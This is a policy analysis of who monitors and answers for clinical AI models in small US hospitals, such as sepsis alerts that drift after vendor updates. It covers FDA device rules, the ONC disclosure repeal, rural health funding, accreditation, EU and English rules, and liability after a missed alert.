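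The regional extension centers had far greater reach than any current AI program. *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, studied all 62 centers. According to Healthcare Innovation's summary, *HSR releases REC study* (2014), the centers recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers, 44% of the national total. The cost works out at about $4,800 per provider if the centers' work with hospitals is ignored. More than two-thirds of critical access hospitals also took part, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Successes of Regional Extension Centers*.

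The government commissioned an outside evaluation, the American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). Gulamali and colleagues cite its finding that 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an electronic record system by 2014, compared with 58% of nonparticipants. The gap was wider for the first stage of federal incentive payments, which 68% of participants and 12% of nonparticipants received, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ONC 5 things to know about regional extension centers EHR adoption*. Practices that already wanted electronic records were probably more likely to join, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the centers.

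This experience is evidence that regional staff can reach small hospitals, but weaker evidence that they could keep models safe. The government paid practices for adopting a record system, which is a task with a clear end point. Monitoring is ongoing, and no comparable payment rewards a hospital for finding that its sepsis alert has failed. The centers' program also lasted only four years. Hospitals kept their record systems afterward, but they would lose monitoring done by outside staff when those staff left.

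Telehealth resource centers may be a closer precedent. Gulamali and colleagues describe 12 regional and two national centers that a federal health agency funds to support remote care. The share of physicians whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022, but the pandemic and wider Medicare coverage explain much of the increase.

### The $50 billion rural health program

The obvious source of money for regional AI support is the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Congress created in 2025. It offers states $10 billion a year for five years. First-year awards ranged from $147 million for New Jersey to $281 million for Texas, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Rural Health Transformation Program* (October 2026). Permitted uses include training and technical assistance for AI in rural hospitals, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Centers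 for Medicare and Medicaid Services Announce Rural Health Transformation Program Funding* (2026). A state could reasonably argue that this covers help with monitoring.

It is hard to say how much states have budgeted for AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, summarizes each state's plan in *RHT Program State Project Abstracts* (2025), but warns that the budget amounts there are "purely illustrative and hypothetical."

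Zionts and Tahir reviewed the states' plans and found that several will create groups to help rural facilities vet, select or monitor AI tools, in some cases with continuing assistance. They don't name these states or say how much money the groups will get. In North Carolina, a fund for rural providers can help them vet vendors and set up governance for their technology, according to the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Institutionalize the Rural Health Innovation Fund (RHIF)*. Northwest AHEC's *Practice Support Update Blog* lists AI decision support among the projects the fund may cover, with applications expected to open in September 2026. The fund could therefore pay for both a sepsis model and advice on governing it, but a hospital might apply only for the model.

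States will mostly measure whether facilities use AI. CMS has no reporting requirements specific to AI, and Zionts and Tahir found that many applications mention tracking only adoption. Vermont's funding for AI scribes requires organizations to report how many clinicians and patients the scribes serve. Connecticut comes closer to monitoring performance because it will track how often AI-powered patient monitors trigger accurate alerts. That measure resembles PPV, so it would not reveal patients the monitors miss.

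Hospitals may not learn much from one another's results either. States must send progress reports to the federal government but don't have to publish them (Zionts, 2026, *$50B Rural Health Transformation Program Needs More Transparency, Groups Say*), so hospitals in one state might never hear that a sepsis model did badly in another.

The money can also change from year to year. CMS announced the second-year awards nine days late, and Illinois received $3 million less than its first-year $193.4 million (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*). Most states' awards changed by less than 2%. The bigger problem comes after year five, when the program ends but the same law's Medicaid cuts, about $900 billion over ten years, continue indefinitely (KFF, 2026). Some state projects will end sooner. Montana plans a center of excellence to analyze rural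 hospitals' services but expects to close it after 2028, according to Healthcare Innovation's *A First Look at States' Rural Health Transformation Ideas*.

Shared monitoring would be cheap by the program's standards. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year and covers ten hospitals, ten analysts could cover 100 hospitals for $1.5 million a year, less than 1% of Illinois's first-year award. Once the federal money stopped, each hospital would have to pay $15,000 a year. Jordan Everson, who worked on the national hospital surveys, told Zionts and Tahir that rural organizations run a high risk of signing contracts they will regret. A contract could, for example, commit a hospital to a model after the money for monitoring it runs out, so a hospital that accepts a funded model could ask for the right to cancel without penalty when the monitoring ends.

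## Who the law and accreditors hold responsible

A hospital keeps its legal duties when outside money for monitoring runs out. In the United States, these duties depend mainly on whether a model counts as a medical device. If it does, FDA oversees its maker, and both the maker and the hospital must report certain harms. If it doesn't, almost no federal rule requires anyone to check that the model still identifies the right patients.

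### Medical device or exempt decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from the device rules if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) contains FDA's current interpretation of these conditions and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The table applies the conditions to a sepsis alert in an EHR.

| Condition for exemption | Does a sepsis alert meet it? |
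|---|---|
| The software does not analyze images, test signals or patterns such as a heart tracing | Perhaps. Occasional vital signs are not a pattern, but FDA counts hourly pulse and oxygen readings as one |
| It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient | Probably, if it meets the first condition |
| It supports a clinician's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | No, according to FDA |
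| The clinician can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on it | No, because the alert is urgent |

The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyzes a patient's information "to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis," and alerts a clinician. The agency reasons that an urgent alert leaves the clinician too little time to review the basis for it, and that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

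The main change in 2026 is that FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The change doesn't help sepsis alerts, because FDA still counts urgency against them. It can help a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

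It is less clear how FDA would treat readmission scores. FDA will not enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, which suggests that it might not enforce them against a 30-day readmission score either. But FDA considers software a device if it predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate and similar readings.

In practice, the line is less firm than it looks in the guidance, which is not binding law. FDA already took the same view of sepsis alerts in its 2022 version, but it does not appear to have forced EHR vendors to submit the sepsis models that hospitals already use. A vendor's claim that a model is exempt may be only the vendor's opinion.

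A hospital can ask the vendor to explain that opinion in writing. FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the data behind the software and the results of validation studies, and by showing clinicians when input values are missing. A small hospital needs this information anyway, and a vendor that claims the exemption should therefore be able to supply it.

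### Reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions

If a model is a device, FDA's reporting rule applies once the maker or the hospital learns that it may have contributed to harm.

| Event | Maker's duty | Hospital's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Report to FDA within 30 days | Report to FDA and the maker within 10 working days |
| Serious injury | Report to FDA within 30 days | Report to the maker within 10 working days, or to FDA if the maker is unknown |
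| Malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Report to FDA within 30 days | None, but the hospital may report voluntarily |

The maker has only five working days if it must act urgently to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must also keep written reporting procedures and send FDA a yearly summary of any reports they made. Critical access hospitals have the same duties.

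These rules suit clear events, such as an infusion pump failing, but drift rarely produces one. In the earlier example, sensitivity falls from 60% to 45% and the model misses nine more patients each year. Nobody can tell which nine, because each one looks like an ordinary miss.

It may be unclear whether the model has malfunctioned. Under the rule, a malfunction is a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the vendor never promised a particular sensitivity at this hospital, a sensitivity of 45% may not breach any specification. A death after a missed alert could still require a report, but only if someone suspects that the software contributed.

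The American Hospital Association points out that FDA's reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. It suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. Those fields would make reports about drift more useful, but a hospital could fill them in only if it had measured both. They would work better in reports from makers, which can compare many sites.

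If the model is exempt, none of these duties applies, but the hospital can still report a problem voluntarily. ECRI, a patient safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A report from one hospital could prompt others to look for the same fault, but an incident network will receive few reports of a decline in a model's performance that nobody has noticed.

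### Pre-approved changes and the 2025 request for comment

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let makers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and the benefits and risks. A maker that follows its plan can release those updates without a new submission.

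Suppose a maker wants to retrain a sepsis model every year. Its plan could require each new version to match the old one's sensitivity on a fixed set of past patients before release. This would catch many bad updates, but not an update that fails only at a hospital whose laboratory sends results late. The law also allows FDA to require that a plan include notices to users if the device does not work as intended. A small hospital would benefit more from these notices than from the plan itself, which it may never see.

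A plan covers changes that the maker chooses to make, not changes in patients or care. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, according to the American Hospital Association. To get this clearance, a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not normally have to study how the product performs in each hospital afterward.

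In September 2025, FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. The comment period closed that December. A year later, the request does not appear to have led to a rule or guidance, so it has added no duty for vendors or hospitals. FDA is still considering related questions. AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes recommendations that the American Hospital Association sent to FDA in October.

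### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) regulates EHR software through a certification program. The program is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive model as part of certified software has had to disclose 31 facts about it, whether or not the model is a medical device. The requirement therefore covers the sepsis alerts that FDA has not reviewed.

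Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these "source attributes," including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The list also included accuracy on the hospital's own data, although a vendor could say this was not available. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their models.

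ONC has repealed both requirements in its HTI-5 rule. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. The disclosure duty therefore formally remains in force for a few more weeks. Certification audits will no longer cover vendors' monitoring for drift, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

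ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria (California Attorney General, 2026). The final rule removed only 14 and revised seven, but it kept the repeal of the AI disclosures. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not single out the AI disclosures.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first point is probably true, but the disclosures' main use is outside direct care. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the repeal, and some said the actual readers were hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams. A manager in a 25-bed hospital could use a disclosure to ask whether the vendor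 had tested a model on rural patients.

The third point has a larger flaw. The FDA doesn't oversee models that are truly exempt, and it does not appear to have enforced its position on the sepsis alerts already in EHRs. For these tools, the repeal removes a federal requirement that nobody has replaced.

The disclosures only described the model. A hospital could learn from them that a vendor planned to check for drift every year, but not whether the model had started to miss patients last month. A small hospital would benefit most from saving copies of the disclosures before December 28, then writing the same 31 items into its next contract and requiring the vendor to revise them after each update.

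### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a sepsis model to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals have had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule covers critical access hospitals because they receive Medicare payments.

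A hospital's duty to search for tools depends on the tools' inputs, not their accuracy. If a sepsis model uses age or sex, the hospital has to identify it and consider the risk of discrimination. The search may miss a model that uses no protected characteristic but works badly for patients who speak little English. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but someone has to notice the worse performance first, and a small hospital has too few of these patients to measure it.

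The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it will consider a hospital's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable, as well as whether it had information from the developer about possible discrimination. The ONC disclosures were an obvious source of that information because they showed whether a model used characteristics such as race or age. After the repeal, hospitals will still have to look for possible discrimination, but they will have less right to the information they need to do so.

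A small hospital can make a reasonable start by asking each vendor which protected characteristics its model uses as inputs and for results by patient group. It should record the answers and any steps it takes. Because these checks are for discrimination, they won't detect a decline in sensitivity that affects all patients equally.

### The Joint Commission and Medicare's conditions

The Joint Commission is the best-known US hospital accreditor. In September 2025, it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which had abandoned its plan for assurance laboratories. They recommend that hospitals set up governance, ask vendors how they tested their tools, monitor tools after launch, assess bias, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially. They also recommend closer monitoring of tools that directly affect patient care. The guidance is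 voluntary and sets no minimum sensitivity or minimum number of cases.

A certification program followed in 2026. Joint Commission leaders said in an interview that they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). But the first organization to earn it was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). One early example can't show whether a 25-bed hospital could pass.

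Radiology departments will have another option, an accreditation program from the American College of Radiology. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the program will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027. It won't assess AI used outside radiology, such as a hospital's sepsis alert.

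Critical access hospitals don't have to follow the Joint Commission's guidance or seek its certification. They don't need its accreditation either, because state inspectors can check that they meet Medicare's conditions. Those conditions are binding and require a quality program that uses data to track medical errors and adverse events, but they don't appear to mention AI. An inspector could ask why a hospital had ignored repeated missed alerts, but that question is less likely if the hospital had never looked for them.

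### Providers and deployers in the European Union

European law has no exemption as broad as the American one. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and most of it needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. For these devices, it gives separate duties to the provider (usually the vendor) and the deployer (here, the hospital).

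| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collect and analyze performance data throughout the product's life | Watch the tool as its instructions describe |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Suspected risk | Investigate and correct, disable or withdraw the tool | Suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities |
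| Serious incident | Report it to the authorities | Tell the provider immediately, then the authorities |

These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI in medical devices falls mainly in the later group. Software that triages emergency patients is on the stand-alone list, so a sepsis model could face the earlier date if a hospital uses it to decide whom to see first. The older medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

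Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. The delay could help small hospitals prepare, but only if vendors use it to write instructions that a nurse can follow.

The act does not excuse a small hospital from the deployer's duties, but it doesn't require the hospital to run its own statistical study, because the monitoring follows the provider's instructions. This division is sensible if the instructions are practical, such as to report every confirmed sepsis case that didn't trigger an alert. If the provider only tells users to remain vigilant, the hospital has a legal duty it can't carry out.

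### England's clinical safety officer

In England, an organization that deploys health software in publicly funded care must follow a national safety standard, which requires it to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in managing clinical risk. Before launch, the officer oversees a log of possible hazards and a written case that the software is safe enough to use. The organization must review the log and the safety case when the software changes, and it must manage any safety incidents. A companion standard requires the manufacturer to appoint its own clinical safety officer.

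The standard gives staff and suppliers a named officer to contact, which many US hospitals lack. If a vendor updates a sepsis model, the officer should ask what effects the change could have and how staff would notice them. Small organizations can share an officer or hire one under contract.

But the officer is a clinician and may not be able to extract data or calculate sensitivity. A hazard log might correctly list "model fails to identify sepsis" with staff vigilance as the safeguard, although experiments on automation bias suggest that this safeguard is weak. The officer needs figures from the vendor or from a search of patients' charts to know whether the model is missing sepsis cases.

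### A sepsis model that fails after an update

Suppose the small US hospital uses a sepsis model that its vendor treats as exempt. In March, the vendor releases an update that lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to 45%. In June, the model gives no alert for a patient, who goes home from the emergency department and dies of sepsis two days later.

No federal rule specifically requires anyone to detect the decline. The hospital's quality program should review the death if staff learn of it, but Medicare does not require the hospital to test the model. After December 28, ONC will no longer require the vendor to manage the model's risks. Unless the contract requires monitoring, the hospital and the vendor could both miss the decline without breaking a rule written for AI.

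If the model is truly exempt, the hospital has no duty to report the death to FDA or the vendor. State law may require the hospital to report certain serious events and may govern what it tells the family.

However, the vendor's opinion does not settle whether the model is exempt. Under FDA's guidance, this alert is a device. If the hospital has information that reasonably suggests the alert contributed to the death, the cautious course is to report the death to FDA and the vendor within ten working days. Under the reporting rule, a report is not an admission that the device caused the death. Even if the hospital has no duty to report, the vendor needs to know because other hospitals may be running the same version.

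**Who may be liable?** The family could bring claims against several parties under state law.

| Party | Possible claim | Main difficulty for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Failed to recognize sepsis that a competent doctor would have found | The signs may have been unclear |
| Hospital | Is responsible for its staff's errors, or ignored a known fault | The hospital may not have known about the fault |
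| Vendor | Released a defective update or failed to warn | The family needs technical evidence, and courts disagree on whether software counts as a product |

A missing alert does not excuse a doctor who overlooks obvious signs. The hospital's legal position becomes much worse if a nurse had already reported several missed cases and nobody acted. Many critical access hospitals belong to counties or other public bodies, and state law may limit claims against these hospitals. The contract can also shift costs between the hospital and the vendor, for example by making the hospital pay for claims arising from its use of the software.

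The family would also have to show that the update made a difference. Even the old version missed 40% of sepsis cases. If the update only removed alerts and added none, the chance that the old version would have flagged this patient is:

(share flagged before − share flagged now) ÷ share missed now = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%

Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, so this figure would not be enough by itself, though some states allow damages for a lost chance of survival. Running the model's old version on the patient's saved data would provide better evidence. If the score was above the alert threshold, the family would have a much stronger case, but they would still need to show that an alert would have led to treatment in time. The vendor may be the only one able to run this test, which is another reason for a hospital to insist on access to logs and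 old versions.

The FDA's full premarket approval often protects a vendor from state lawsuits over a device's design, but its more common 510(k) clearance usually doesn't.

A new EU directive on defective products eases the same problem for patients. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, covers defects caused by updates under the maker's control, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the patient to prove, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm.

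### The hospital's duty and the vendor's duty

The best argument for placing the duty on the hospital is that it controls how the model affects care. It chooses the threshold, decides who responds and can stop using the tool. It also learns about missed patients, whom the vendor may never hear about. A vendor held responsible for every death after a missed alert might raise its prices or stop selling to small hospitals. A hospital that can't oversee a model can also leave it turned off.

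But a legal duty does not give a hospital the patients or the analyst it needs to detect a decline sooner. The small hospital in this example would need more than a year, so holding it liable for not noticing earlier would punish it for failing to do something it could not do. It might then keep fewer records, for fear that they could become evidence in court. Federal law offers some protection for information that hospitals collect to report to a patient safety organization, but not for ordinary medical records.

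The argument for holding the vendor responsible is strongest when an update causes the problem. The vendor chose to make the update, can run both versions on data from the same past patients, and can correct the fault everywhere. It can also spread the cost over hundreds of customers. The American Hospital Association also wants vendors to have this responsibility, though not for exempt decision support.

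The vendor can't be responsible for problems that only the hospital can correct, such as a threshold the hospital raised to reduce alerts or results that its laboratory starts sending late. A fair division would make the vendor responsible for testing updates, monitoring the inputs it can see and warning its customers. The hospital would report confirmed missed cases and stop using the model when it receives a serious warning.

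Either duty also requires someone who can demand the records. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in six states. Within three months, CMS had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve, which raised the share to 84%. Medicare could require its vendors to hand over such figures, but CMS did not publish its findings, and they became public only because a campaign group sued for the records.
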